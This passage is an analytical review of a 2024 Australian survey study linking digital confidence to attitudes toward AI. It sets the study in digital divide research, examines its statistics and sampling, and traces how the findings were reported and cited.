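# "The digital divide in action": the 2024 study by Sarah Vivienne Bentley and colleagues on digital confidence and attitudes to AI

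## What was known about digital exclusion and attitudes to AI before the survey

"The digital divide in action" is a study by Sarah Vivienne Bentley, Claire Naughtin, Melanie McGrath, Jessica Irons and Patrick Cooper, published in *AI and Ethics* in March 2024. They surveyed 303 people and found that those who felt less capable with digital technology tended to view artificial intelligence (AI) less favourably. The researchers concluded that digital exclusion is likely to "spill over" into people's experience of AI.

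The digital divide is the gap between people who can get, afford and use digital technology to their benefit and people who cannot. People in the second group are digitally excluded. Researchers began with a much narrower idea of the divide, and the way they widened it largely explains why Bentley's team asked about feelings.

### From access to benefit

The phrase "digital divide" came out of the United States in the mid-1990s and at first meant the gap between people who had a computer and an internet connection and people who did not. Jan van Dijk, in his 2017 encyclopedia entry *Digital Divide*, dates this focus on access to about 1999 to 2002. Researchers in those years counted computers and connections and correlated the counts with income, education, age, gender and race.

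Gaps in physical access started to shrink in richer countries soon after 2000, and by 2005 many observers thought the problem was nearly solved. Van Dijk (2006) disagreed in *Digital divide research, achievements and shortcomings*, estimating that in the most developed countries about 90% of the highest social strata had computers and the internet, compared with about 40% of the lowest. He also found that the divide in skills and use was persisting or widening.

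Van Dijk's remedy was to treat access as a process with four stages. A person first has to want the technology, then get hold of it, then learn to operate it and find things with it, and then actually use it for something. When a new technology arrives, the process starts again, wholly or partly. Van Dijk also had an account of causes, in which unequal resources produce unequal access, unequal access produces unequal participation in society, and that in turn feeds back into unequal resources. Put the two together and the same people should begin each new round at a disadvantage. (He was writing about computers, but AI is an obvious candidate for the next round.)

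The sociologist Eszter Hargittai named the gap in skills and use the "second-level" divide in 2002. *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2014) analysed a September 2011 survey of about 1,200 people in the Netherlands. It found that people with little education spent more of their free time online than highly educated people did, but that the two groups did different things there. Across several studies, van Dijk reports, better-educated people used the internet more for work, careers and study, while less-educated people used it more for entertainment, shopping and messaging.

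In 2015 Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper, who studies digital inequality at the London School of Economics, described a third level of the digital divide, which is the difference in how much people who are online benefit from it in the rest of their lives.

In *Exploring the Intersection of the Digital Divide and Artificial Intelligence*, Carter, Liu and Cantrell (2020) illustrate the second level of the digital divide with a woman looking for a flat to rent, and the example can be extended to the other two levels. At the first level, she has no device or connection, so she never sees the online listings. At the second, she can open the rental site Zillow but may be unable to use it well because she reads poorly, struggles with the language or does not trust the site. At the third, she uses the site well and sends off a dozen applications, but is no better housed than if she had never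 gone online.

Trust is an odd item in that list because it isn't a skill. Researchers noticed feelings of this kind early on but seldom focused on them. Van Dijk's *A Framework for Digital Divide Research* sets out four kinds of access. The first is "mental access", which people lack when low interest, computer anxiety or an unattractive technology has kept them from getting even basic experience. Van Dijk's 2006 review calls this "motivational access" and describes the people without it as "want-nots" as well as have-nots. In several European and American surveys between 1999 and 2003, half of the respondents without a connection said they would refuse one. In a 2003 survey, more than 30% of new American internet users described themselves as moderately or highly technophobic, as did 10% of experienced users, which suggests that practice may reduce the fear but does not remove it altogether.

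How able people feel can also differ from how able they are. In the performance tests that van Dijk reviewed, men and women did equally well, although the men had rated their own skills higher than the women had in questionnaires beforehand. He treats this as a weakness of self-ratings, which it is when the aim is to measure skill, but a researcher who wants to know how capable people feel needs self-ratings.

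### Australia in 2023

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2023) is the standard measure of digital inclusion in Australia. Its researchers surveyed 5,132 people between June and December 2022 and scored them on access, affordability and digital ability. People with an overall score of 45 or below are classed as highly excluded, and those above 45 but below 61 as excluded. The index found that 9.4% of Australians were highly excluded and another 14.2% were excluded, a total of 23.6%, down from 27.2% in 2021. This total matches the "almost a quarter" in the plain-language account of the 2024 study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where Bentley works.

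Older people were the most excluded, with 42.3% of those over 75 highly excluded, compared with 32.5% of people who had not finished secondary school, 28.2% of those in public housing and 24.5% of people with a disability. The index's summary report, *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2023), also records a gap of 28.8 points between the richest and poorest fifths of households, up from 25.3 in 2020. First Nations people scored 7.5 points below other Australians nationally. The gap was 21.6 points in remote areas and 23.5 in very remote areas.

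Digital ability was the lowest of the national scores, at 64.9, compared with 72.0 for access and 95.0 for affordability. People over 75 trailed the national average by 18.0 points on access and 41.6 on ability, and their ability score had fallen over three years while the national one rose slightly. Cost was still a problem for them, as almost two-thirds would have had to spend more than 5% of household income to keep a good connection. But a cheaper or faster connection would not have narrowed the larger gap, which was in ability.

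Neither confidence nor attitudes to AI is among the three dimensions of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index. The index's *Key findings and next steps* (2023) did warn that generative AI, which produces text and images, could entrench existing inequalities and create new ones. The researchers planned to adapt their measures to such systems.

### Earlier work on attitudes to AI

Carter, Liu and Cantrell had made a similar forecast three years earlier. Their 2020 review covered 118 publications: 53 research papers on the digital divide, 56 on AI, and nine newspaper articles on one or the other. From these they developed the idea of an "AI divide" with the same three levels as the digital divide: unequal access to AI, unequal ability to use it, and unequal results from using it. They expected it to reinforce the older divide, partly because McKinsey had forecast that jobs needing only basic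 digital skills could shrink by 10% in a decade while jobs needing advanced ones grew. The review organises existing work and sets out a research agenda, but it contains no new data on what people know or feel.

A Dutch team did collect such data for *The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed 1,088 people aged 16 to 92 in June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT was released. Their data are older than those of Bentley's team, although the paper appeared online only in February 2024, after Bentley's team had run its own survey. They used "AI" to mean the systems that choose what people see on news and entertainment sites. Respondents answered four factual questions about these systems, rated their own skill in dealing with them, and said how much they liked having content tailored to them. The researchers then used a statistical method to group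 people with similar answers, and settled on five groups.

| Group | Share of sample | Average age | Knowledge (1–5) | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Attitude (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 43.9% | 49 | 3.78 | 2.43 | 2.73 |
| Expert advocates | 24.7% | 42 | 4.50 | 4.01 | 3.41 |
| Expert sceptics | 15.2% | 56 | 3.93 | 2.59 | 1.00 |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9.3% | 62 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
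| Neutral unskilled | 6.8% | 58 | 3.22 | 1.00 | 2.61 |

The two unskilled groups look much like the people at the bottom of the Australian index, in that they were older than the average users and more of them had little education. The expert advocates scored highest on both skill and liking for AI, and the unskilled sceptics scored lowest on both. Two other groups, which together make up 22% of the sample, did not follow this pattern. The "expert sceptics" knew as much as the average users and rated their skills about the same, yet gave AI the lowest possible mark. The "neutral unskilled" rated their own skills at the very bottom but were no more hostile to AI than average.

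The exact shares are not very reliable. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,425 people surveyed that November, they found the two unskilled groups and the expert sceptics again, but not the other two groups.

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, which asked about self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, cyber defence and autonomous weapons. The study scored each 2020 respondent's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on reported use and two knowledge questions. Compared with people with low familiarity, those with high familiarity were 9% more supportive of self-driving vehicles, 10% more supportive of robotic surgery and 6% more supportive of cyber defence, but no more supportive of autonomous weapons.

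The researchers also argue that familiarity "cut both ways". People familiar with AI tended to support it more, but people familiar with a task that AI would take over, such as driving, were expected to support it less, because people who do a job themselves are reluctant to hand it to a machine. The evidence for the second claim is thinner. More than 60% of people who had used ride-hailing apps, and so were used to letting someone else drive, supported self-driving vehicles, against 42% of people who had never used such an app. But people with a driving licence were only slightly less supportive than people without one, and with just 123 non-drivers in the sample, the difference was not statistically significant.

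In both the Dutch and American studies, people's views of AI seem more closely related to their sense of their own experience and ability than to what they can correctly say about it, which bears on Bentley's question. When Horowitz and colleagues examined the parts of their familiarity score separately, reported use of AI accounted for the link with support, and the knowledge questions showed no link. In the Dutch data, attitudes correlated with self-rated skill at 0.39 and with tested knowledge at 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation. I would be wary of relying too heavily on this pattern.

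Both teams asked only a few knowledge questions, and the American questions may have been too difficult. Answers to two self-rating questions also tend to resemble each other anyway.

### The question Bentley's team took up

Bentley worked in product design before studying psychology. According to a CSIRO staff profile, Bentley managed multimedia projects at the publisher Dorling Kindersley and then interactive products at VideoNetworks, both in Britain, between 1995 and 2002. Bentley completed a psychology degree in 2015 and a doctorate in psychology at the University of Queensland in 2019, and specialises in the social identity approach, which explains how people think and feel through their groups and social surroundings. At CSIRO, Bentley joined the Responsible Innovation programme and studied how AI affects the people and groups with most to gain or lose from it.

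People can own a device, have a connection, and still give up on using them, which raises the question of whether giving up becomes part of how they see themselves. According to CSIRO's account of the study, people with little access gain little familiarity with technology, lose confidence, disengage, and end up with a settled sense that they are not "digitally capable". If that sense is about themselves rather than a particular device, it should also affect how they approach new technologies, including ones they have hardly tried.

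The earlier studies had tested parts of this idea. Horowitz and colleagues measured familiarity with AI, but not how people felt about digital technology in general. Wang and colleagues came closer, because they also asked people to rate their ability to protect their privacy online, for example by deleting their browsing history. Each extra point on that five-point scale multiplied the odds of being an expert advocate rather than an average user by about ten. But protecting privacy is a narrow skill, and the study looked at only one kind of AI. Neither team had broadly measured people's ease with digital technology and compared it with their hopes, fears and expectations of AI in general. Bentley and colleagues devised such a measure, which they called digital confidence, and used it to survey Australian adults in late 2023.

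## The survey of late 2023 and what it found

Bentley and colleagues defined digital confidence as awareness of digital technology, familiarity with it, and a sense of competence in using it. A man may know that his bank has an app and have watched his daughter pay bills with it, yet be sure that he would make mistakes using it alone. He has awareness and some familiarity but lacks the sense of competence, which is close to what psychologists call self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a task. Because the measure is of feeling rather than skill, someone who feels comfortable online could score well even if they often fall for phishing emails.

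The team treated the three parts as a single measure. This simplifies the analysis, but one score cannot show which part matters. When Horowitz and colleagues analysed the parts of their own familiarity score separately, only reported use of AI was associated with support for it. If familiarity also accounted for most of the association in the Australian data, the result would be more about how much people had used technology than about how capable they felt.

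### The sample and the questions

In the paper's abstract, the researchers describe their respondents as a "diverse online community sample". A community sample consists of members of the public rather than, say, psychology students. "Diverse" means that the respondents varied in age, income and so on. CSIRO's account makes a stronger claim with the phrase "representative selection", because a representative sample has to contain each group in roughly its true proportion.

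Respondents rated their confidence with digital technology, then answered questions about their hopes, fears and expectations for AI. The study also covered their digital access and digital well-being, meaning how well they felt as a result of using technology.

Two of the measures concerned AI, and the main result depends on the distinction between them. One was people's experience of AI built into everyday products and services, such as film recommendations or a route planner. The other was their general attitude towards AI. A person can like the route planner and still think that AI will be bad for the world.

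General attitudes to AI are hard to reduce to one number. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* describes a common questionnaire, the GAAIS, which Bentley's team include among their references. Its positive dimension covers beliefs such as that AI can create economic opportunities, and a separate negative dimension covers worries about ethical risks, misuse and loss of control. Someone can score high on both. So when researchers find that confident people are "more positive" about AI, those people may hope for more from it, fear it less, or both, and these would call for rather different responses.

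### Who felt less confident

Women, older people, and people with lower salaries, less digital access or lower digital well-being all reported less digital confidence. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. If about half the sample were women, and the team used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in a plain comparison of the two averages, the gender gap must have been at least about 0.23 standard deviations to reach significance, a minimum that is small by convention. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

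Three of the five findings are consistent with the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which classes older people, poorer people and people with worse access as excluded. This makes the result less surprising but more useful, because the scale of digital confidence was new and its agreement with the index suggests that it measures what it was meant to measure.

Women reported less confidence than men, although they are not on CSIRO's list of the Australians most likely to be digitally excluded, which includes older people, people in remote areas, people on lower incomes and First Nations peoples. In the performance tests that van Dijk reviewed, women did as well as men although they had rated themselves lower, and the same may be true of the women in this survey. If so, their lower confidence does not imply lower ability, and a course in basic computer skills could miss the problem.

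Digital well-being differs from the other four predictors. Unlike age, it could easily be affected by digital confidence, because feeling unsure of oneself with technology could make using it unpleasant, and unpleasant experiences could in turn lower confidence. The two measures also overlap, since both are based on how people say they feel about using technology, so some link between them is almost guaranteed.

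The remaining predictors are also correlated with one another. Retired people are older and mostly draw no salary, and people with little money buy fewer devices. A difference in confidence between high and low earners may therefore be partly due to age. A regression can help separate these effects by estimating the link with each characteristic while holding the others constant, but its estimates are less reliable when the characteristics are closely correlated and the sample is only 303.

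### How confidence changed the link between experience and attitude

The study's main result is that digital confidence moderated the relationship between people's experience of everyday AI and their general attitudes towards AI. Moderation means that the strength or direction of the link between two things depends on a third. Researchers usually test for it by fitting an equation of this form:

attitude = b0 + b1 × experience + b2 × confidence + b3 × (experience × confidence)

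When each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average, b1 is the slope for a person of average confidence, who scores 0. The slope is how much more favourable a person's attitude is, on average, for each extra unit of good experience. For anyone else, it is b1 + b3 × confidence. If b3 is zero, the slope is the same for everyone, so confidence does not moderate the relationship between experience and attitude.

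In an invented example, b0 is 0, b1 is 0.30, b2 is 0.20 and b3 is 0.15. The slope is then 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 for someone one unit below average in confidence, and 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 for someone one unit above. Good experience of everyday AI therefore goes with a much better opinion of AI among confident people, but only a slightly better one among unconfident people. The table gives the attitudes the equation predicts when b3 is 0.15 and when it is −0.15, with the other values unchanged. "Poor" and "good" experience are one unit below and above average.

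| Digital confidence | b3 = +0.15: slope | Attitude with poor experience | Attitude with good experience | b3 = −0.15: slope | Attitude with poor experience | Attitude with good experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below average | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.65 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| One unit above average | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

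If b3 is positive, unconfident people stay cool towards AI even when their own experience of it has been good, as if they put that experience down to luck or did not count it as evidence about AI in general. If b3 is negative, confident people think reasonably well of AI whatever their experience, while unconfident people range from strong dislike to mild approval depending on how their encounters have gone. Provided that the links are causal, pleasant, well-designed AI products would do little for unconfident people's attitudes in the first case and a great deal in the second.

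Both patterns count as moderation, and the researchers report in the abstract that moderation occurred, but not which pattern it took. The simpler finding in CSIRO's account, that "the more digitally confident people felt, the more positive they were about AI", does not identify the pattern either, because it describes b2. In both halves of the table, confident people average 0.20 and unconfident people −0.20 when good and poor experiences are pooled, so the simple association is the same.

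The equation is symmetrical in experience and confidence, so a positive b3 means that experience matters more to confident people and also that confidence matters more to people with good experience. No statistical test can favour one description over the other. Bentley's team called confidence the moderator because their theory treats it as something people bring with them to AI, which is a reasonable choice but not one the survey could test.

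### Moderation and the chain of causes

The paper's subtitle is "how experiences of digital technology shape future relationships with artificial intelligence". "Shape" is a causal word and "future" implies a sequence, and CSIRO's explanation of how poor access ends in low confidence has the same form. A causal chain of this kind is called mediation, and it needs two equations rather than one:

confidence = a0 + a1 × past experience

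attitude = c0 + c1 × past experience + c2 × confidence

The part of the effect that occurs through confidence is a1 × c2. With invented numbers again, if one unit of worse past experience lowers confidence by 0.40, and each one-unit drop in confidence lowers attitudes by 0.30, then the experience lowers attitudes by 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 through confidence.

A moderation result is not evidence for such a chain. The coefficient b3 in the moderation equation could be large even if a1 were zero, meaning that people's past dealings with technology had no effect on their confidence. The moderation result also concerns people's experience of everyday AI, whereas the chain starts from their history with digital technology in general.

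Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, report the moderation result from Bentley's study correctly, but in the next sentence they cite the same study for the claim that bad digital experiences reduce trust and perpetuate "a cycle of exclusion". That claim describes change over time. Bentley's team ran a cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, so they could not see whether anyone's confidence fell or how that person's attitudes changed afterwards.

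A different order of events could have produced the same answers. The survey took place about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and an office worker who had spent that year getting useful help from it might well have become both fonder of AI and more confident with technology generally. In a small study by Currie and colleagues, 29 caregivers of children with asthma, all living in subsidised housing in Washington, tried an AI system that conducted interviews. Some were unsure at first but mostly grew more comfortable, and one called it a first good experience with AI, adding, "I'm old school, but maybe we can give it a chance now". The evidence is weak because researchers were in the room and there was no comparison group, but it suggests that using AI can change how a person feels about technology, as well as the reverse.

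A third factor could also explain both digital confidence and positive attitudes to AI. A job that involves computers might raise confidence and provide good experiences of AI. Cheerful people may also give kinder ratings to themselves and to everything else.

Surveying the same people again would help establish the order of events. Researchers could then test whether confidence in the first year predicts attitudes in the second among people whose attitudes started out the same. Bergdahl and colleagues, whose work Bentley's team cite, had already taken this approach to a related question, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals how basic psychological needs influence attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2023). They studied how attitudes to AI relate to basic psychological needs, including the need to feel competent, and set out to supply the longitudinal research that they found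 lacking. Hidden causes could still explain a link found in a repeated survey, but an experiment would make that much less likely. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group training that raises digital confidence, then see whether their view of AI improves.

The researchers word some claims more carefully than others. In CSIRO's account, they write that attitudes and experiences of AI "were linked to" feelings about digital technology, which the survey can support. They then conclude that exclusion is "likely to spill over" if nobody deals with it, a forecast that rests on their theory and decades of earlier research into the digital divide at least as much as on the 303 people surveyed.

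### Shared bias in the answers

Every measure in the moderation result was self-reported by the same people on the same occasion. Some people choose high ratings on any questionnaire, and others avoid the ends of the scale. If such habits accounted for 20% of the variation in confidence scores and 20% of the variation in attitude scores, the two would correlate at 0.20 even if they were otherwise unrelated.

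The order of the questions could add to this. Someone who has just admitted to feeling lost with digital technology may then judge AI more harshly than if the AI questions had come first. Randomizing the order of the two blocks would show how much difference the order makes.

This problem threatens the simple association between confidence and attitudes more than it threatens the moderation. A habit of giving high answers makes all of a person's scores rise together, but it doesn't particularly explain why experience and attitude would be more strongly linked in confident people than in unconfident ones. The moderation is vulnerable to a ceiling effect instead. If confident people already rate AI nearly at the top of the scale, their scores have little room to rise with better experience, and the slope will look flatter for them than it really is. That would produce a negative b3 even if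 there were no real moderation.

### What 303 people can settle

Suppose the survey had found a correlation of 0.30 between confidence and attitudes (again an invented figure). The standard way to estimate its precision is to convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical, where 0.30 becomes 0.310. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(303 − 3), or 0.058. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.40. A sample of this size is therefore large enough to establish that a moderate link exists, but the upper estimate of its strength is about twice the lower one. The first of Bergdahl's two studies had 8,806 respondents in six European countries, and the same correlation there would have an interval of 0.28 to 0.32.

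Estimates of moderation are less precise. In the invented example with b3 at 0.15, and assuming that experience and confidence are unrelated, 303 respondents would give b3 a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. The slope could then be anywhere from about zero to 0.30 for unconfident people and from 0.30 to 0.60 for confident people. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because the moderation term multiplies two imperfect scores and is affected by the errors in both. One survey of 303 people is enough to take the moderation result seriously, but researchers would need a second sample before relying much on the estimated size of the effect.

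Small numbers also limit what the study can show about the most excluded Australians. The index classed 9.4% of the population as highly excluded, so a perfectly proportioned sample of 303 would include about 28 such people. First Nations people are just under 4% of the population, so the same sample would include around ten, far too few to analyse separately.

An online survey cannot be perfectly representative, because it misses people who are offline, the group the digital divide affects most. But surveys can include them. In 2024, ADM+S, the Australian research centre on automated decision-making whose survey data go into the index, asked more than 5,500 adults about generative AI, including a large sample of First Nations communities and people who had never used the internet.

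British evidence gives some idea of how the missing people might have answered. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation repeated over several years, reports separately on people with very low digital familiarity. Most of them expected AI to have a negative or neutral effect on society, and they were more pessimistic than the wider public. If offline Australians resemble them, the Australian survey left out many people who had low digital confidence and were unenthusiastic about AI.

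Online recruitment leaves out people who have hardly used digital technology. This probably makes the link between confidence and attitudes look weaker than it is, because the sample covers only part of the range of confidence. If the true correlation among all adults were 0.30, and confidence varied only 80% as much among online respondents as in the population, the expected correlation in the survey would be about 0.24. Data from online respondents also cannot show whether the moderation result extends to the people left out, since the slope may not keep changing in the same way among them.

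## What the authors recommended and how the paper has been used

Bentley's team submitted the paper to *AI and Ethics* on 12 December 2023, soon after running the survey. The journal accepted it on 29 February 2024, published it online on 18 March, and included it in the November 2024 issue (volume 4, pages 901 to 915). CSIRO funded the research.

Bentley and Naughtin then wrote an article about the study for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to the public. They also said in the article what they think should be done. CSIRO republished it as its plain-language account of the study.

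### The argument for inclusive AI

In the article that CSIRO republished, Bentley and Naughtin describe digital exclusion as missing out on the social, educational and economic benefits of being online. The pandemic made these losses obvious, because someone stuck at home without a connection could lose work and company and miss vital health information. Countries now talk about "inclusive AI", a term the two researchers don't define. They argue that nobody will achieve it without also addressing existing digital exclusion.

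Bentley and colleagues begin with the finding that some groups feel less confident with digital technology than others. Their survey supports this directly, at least for people who are online.

They then argue that access and skills are not enough to include people, who must also feel able to use them. This is plausible and fits the Dutch data, in which attitudes to AI were more closely related to self-rated skill than to tested knowledge. But self-rated confidence cannot establish the claim, because people who lack the skill can get the same low score as people who only doubt themselves. To show that confidence itself matters, researchers would have to compare people who have the same access and tested skill but differ in confidence.

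The last part of the argument is that existing exclusion will carry over to AI unless somebody deals with it. Bentley and Naughtin start by treating exclusion as a loss of benefits, but they expect it to affect people's "perceptions, attitudes and experiences with AI". Connecting those effects to lost benefits requires assuming that people with a poorer view of AI will use it less, and that using it less will leave them worse off. Van Dijk's theory supplies the first link, since he held that people have to want a technology before they get it and learn it. The second link depends on the product, because people lose nothing by avoiding a bad chatbot.

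Bentley and Naughtin want countries to keep reducing the digital divide and to make sure that the rise of AI does not slow or undo this work. Besides better access and infrastructure, they want action on the divide's knock-on effects on people's engagement, aptitude and confidence. They also say that AI tools can be inclusive only if feelings of exclusion do not carry over to them. These recommendations are fairly general and do not include a particular programme, target or design method.

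Bentley and Naughtin give examples of AI that could help excluded people. Computer vision can track a tennis ball during a match and turn its path into sound for blind spectators. Analysts have used AI to study online job adverts, aiming to improve employment among First Nations peoples and other under-represented groups. Chatbots, which Bentley and Naughtin describe as still at an early stage, might make medical services cheaper and easier to reach.

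Digital confidence matters much more in some of these cases than in others. A blind tennis fan only has to listen, and a job seeker may benefit from the analysis of job adverts without knowing that it involved AI. But the patient with the chatbot has to open it, describe a symptom and judge the reply. If low confidence does keep people from benefiting from AI, it should do so mainly with products they have to operate themselves. A government that wanted quick results for excluded people might therefore start with AI that works in the background, then take on the harder job of building people's confidence with services where they can't avoid using the software.

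Currie and colleagues' Washington trial of an AI interviewer gives some idea of what that harder job involves. Of the caregivers who took part, 41.4% reported household budgets of $10,000 a year or less. Early testers had trouble with reading, navigation and typing, so the developers enlarged the text, raised the contrast and let people speak their answers. They also instructed the system to ask one question at a time in plain language. One researcher stayed on hand during the interviews to help with technical problems.

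Of the 29 caregivers, 25 found the questions easy to understand. One who seldom used computers said the system "was simple enough for me to figure out". Others said that having a person there had helped. Everyone got both the careful design and the human helper, so the trial cannot show which mattered more. The two differ greatly in cost, because a developer can enlarge the text once for everybody but a helper has to be paid for every session.

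Bentley and Naughtin write that "we first have to ensure" that feelings of exclusion don't spill over, which seems to imply that confidence must come before inclusive tools. But in the trial, at least some of the Washington caregivers seem to have gained confidence by using a tool that suited them. If so, confidence and inclusive tools can develop together.

### Low confidence and reasonable caution

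Bentley and Naughtin treat a less favourable view of AI among people who lack digital confidence as a sign that exclusion is spreading, but people can also have good reasons to think poorly of AI.

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. One woman refuses to try it because she is afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Her neighbour, a retired pharmacist, tried it, caught it giving the wrong dose, and went back to telephoning the clinic. On a questionnaire, both might give AI the same low rating. A volunteer could help the first woman a lot in an afternoon, but would have nothing to teach the pharmacist. If the lesson goes well, the first woman may learn enough to spot the wrong dose herself, and she would then be more included than before without liking AI any more.

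Wang's "expert sceptics", who disliked AI although they knew as much about it as the average users, may include people like the pharmacist. *Digital Lives 25* (2025), a survey report from auDA, the body that runs Australia's .au web addresses, hints at the same thing. It found that most Australians now use AI and that demand for stronger regulation has grown along with use. This trend across the population doesn't prove that the heaviest users are the ones asking for rules, but it does suggest that wider use of AI need not make a country less wary of it.

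The Washington trial gives better evidence on this point because it measured both comfort and preference in the same people. Twenty-seven of the 29 caregivers felt comfortable during the AI interview, yet 13 said they would rather talk to a human, so at least 11 were comfortable with the AI and still preferred a person. One of them liked having the questions read aloud, but preferred a real person "because they can understand better". Politeness may have inflated the comfort figure, since the researchers were in the room. Even so, low confidence does not easily explain why people who had just used the AI without trouble would prefer a human.

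Some British charities describe inclusion in a way that allows for such people. *AI shifts the goalposts of digital inclusion*, from the poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, says everyone should have an equal opportunity to learn about AI and how to use it "if they choose to do so". By that standard the pharmacist is fully included. *The new digital divide*, from the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, has a diagram that includes confidence, trust, safety and choice among the attitudes that contribute to inclusion. A person can have plenty of confidence but little trust, and a single score for how favourably they view AI would not show the difference.

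Bentley and Naughtin ask for help with confidence, engagement and aptitude, which would be worth having even if it changed nobody's opinion of AI. They never write that people ought to like AI. The objection is to using attitudes as the measure of success. If a government judged its digital inclusion programme by how warmly people spoke of AI, advertising AI could improve the results and teaching people to check its answers could worsen them.

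The two researchers acknowledge "a slew of associated risks" in half a sentence before turning to the benefits, and their article doesn't consider whether someone who takes those risks seriously counts as excluded. The survey asked about fears as well as hopes. Fear of looking foolish in front of a machine suggests exclusion more than fear of losing one's job to it does, so an analysis that separated the two would be more useful for policy than an overall attitude score.

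### The article for the public

The Conversation publishes under a Creative Commons licence, which lets other outlets reprint its articles for free. By 26 March, eight days after the paper went online, the Australian business site SmartCompany had reprinted the article as *Will AI help bridge the ‘digital divide’ or make it worse?* (2024). On the same day, another Australian news site ran a third-person version with "life and death" in its headline. The phrase comes from a remark the UN Secretary-General made about the digital divide in 2020, during the pandemic, and is unrelated to the survey's findings on confidence or AI.

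It is easy to read too much into two differences between the article and the paper's abstract. The article calls the sample "representative", while the abstract calls it "diverse". Both can be true, because survey companies often recruit online respondents to quotas, so that the sample matches the population in, say, age and gender but not necessarily in digital confidence. The article also gives the sample size only as "hundreds", so even readers who accept that the sample is representative can't judge how precise the results are.

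The other, more important difference is that the article replaces the moderation result with the simpler claim that more confident people were more positive about AI. That isn't a contradiction either, and few newspaper readers would want an explanation of moderation. But the omitted result is the most relevant to policy, because the direction of the moderation affects whether a government should start by building people's confidence, as Bentley and Naughtin recommend, or by improving products.

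The article also omits digital well-being, one of five characteristics associated with digital confidence in the abstract. The other four (gender, age, salary and access) are all familiar from earlier work on the digital divide, so the omission makes the account tidier. It also removes the only finding about whether using technology leaves people feeling well, which a designer could do more about than a user's age or salary.

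### Citations

Crossref, which registers academic publications and records citations between them, had counted 74 citations of the paper by 5 May 2026, or almost three a month since it appeared online. The total does not show how the citing researchers used the paper. Some may have borrowed the digital confidence scale or tested the moderation result on new respondents, and others may have cited it only to support the general claim that the digital divide affects AI.

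Currie and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper in *JAMIA Open* came out too late for that count, cite Bentley's study (reference 21) as background in a passage on why marginalised communities are slow to adopt AI. Instead of the digital confidence scale, they used their own questionnaire, which covered topics such as whether the AI's questions were clear and whether people felt heard. Their 29 respondents were too few to test the moderation result, although the caregivers in their study were the kind of people that online surveys tend to miss.

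Besides the moderation result, they take two claims from Bentley's study. One is that low familiarity, limited access and weak skills "contribute to lower digital confidence". The survey found lower confidence among people with less access, but it could not establish that limited access was a cause, as the word "contribute" implies. The claim about familiarity is close to circular, because Bentley's team defined digital confidence partly by familiarity.

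The other is the claim about "a cycle of exclusion", which goes beyond the survey's data. The cycle resembles the sequence that Bentley and Naughtin describe in their article, from poor access through lost confidence to disengagement. But they attribute that sequence to earlier research on the digital divide, before they discuss their own survey. Currie's team seem to have credited the 2024 study with an idea from that earlier research. Their trial doesn't depend on the claim, but a health researcher who relied on the passage would wrongly think that the study had observed the cycle among its 303 Australian participants.

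No replication or published critique of the survey had been found by then, although one could easily have been missed among the more than seventy works that cite the paper.

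## How the findings compare with studies from 2025 and 2026

Without a replication, the best check on Bentley and colleagues' findings comes from studies that other teams ran for their own purposes. None of the studies discussed here used the digital confidence scale, so they can make the paper's claims more or less believable but cannot replicate its result.

The studies also differed in whether they measured people's trust in AI, their opinion of it, or only their use of it. An accountant may use a chatbot every day because her firm expects it, check every figure because she doesn't trust it, and still think that AI will do the world good.

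### Who is left out

The 2025 edition of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, by Thomas and colleagues, covers people whom Bentley's online survey could not reach. According to the index's page *How we collect the data*, the researchers send invitations by post and accept answers on paper. The 2025 edition draws on 3,065 people in the national survey and 2,805 First Nations people in two related projects. The fieldwork ran between February 2024 and May 2025, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's entry on the *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*. The previous edition used answers from 2022, so Bentley's survey fell between the two rounds of data collection.

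The national average for digital ability rose by 8.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 editions, to 73.6. Among people over 75 it rose from 23.3 to 41.5, and among people who had not finished secondary school from 38.5 to 54.4. Thomas and colleagues think these two groups probably improved because some of these people went online for the first time and because digital skills programmes helped. People over 75 were still 32.1 points below the national average, compared with 41.6 before.

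The index now counts confidence as part of digital ability, but combines it with skills and knowledge in one score, so the rise doesn't by itself show that Australians feel more capable. It does suggest that the confidence levels Bentley's team recorded in late 2023 are out of date. The link between confidence and attitudes to AI may have changed less, because confidence can rise across the population without changing who is more confident than others.

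An online survey repeated today would also reach different people. Some Australians over 75 who were offline in 2023 could now answer it, and many would be beginners. The average confidence of older respondents could therefore fall even if every older Australian had become more confident.

The new edition also covered generative AI, which 45.6% of Australians had recently used. The index's case study *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025) puts the figure at 69.1% for people aged 18 to 34 and 15.5% for those aged 65 to 74. The index's researchers reported similar gaps by education and occupation in an article for the public, *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025). Among people with a bachelor's degree, 62.2% had used generative AI, compared with 20.6% of those who had not completed high school. The figure was 67.9% for professionals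 and 31.8% for labourers.

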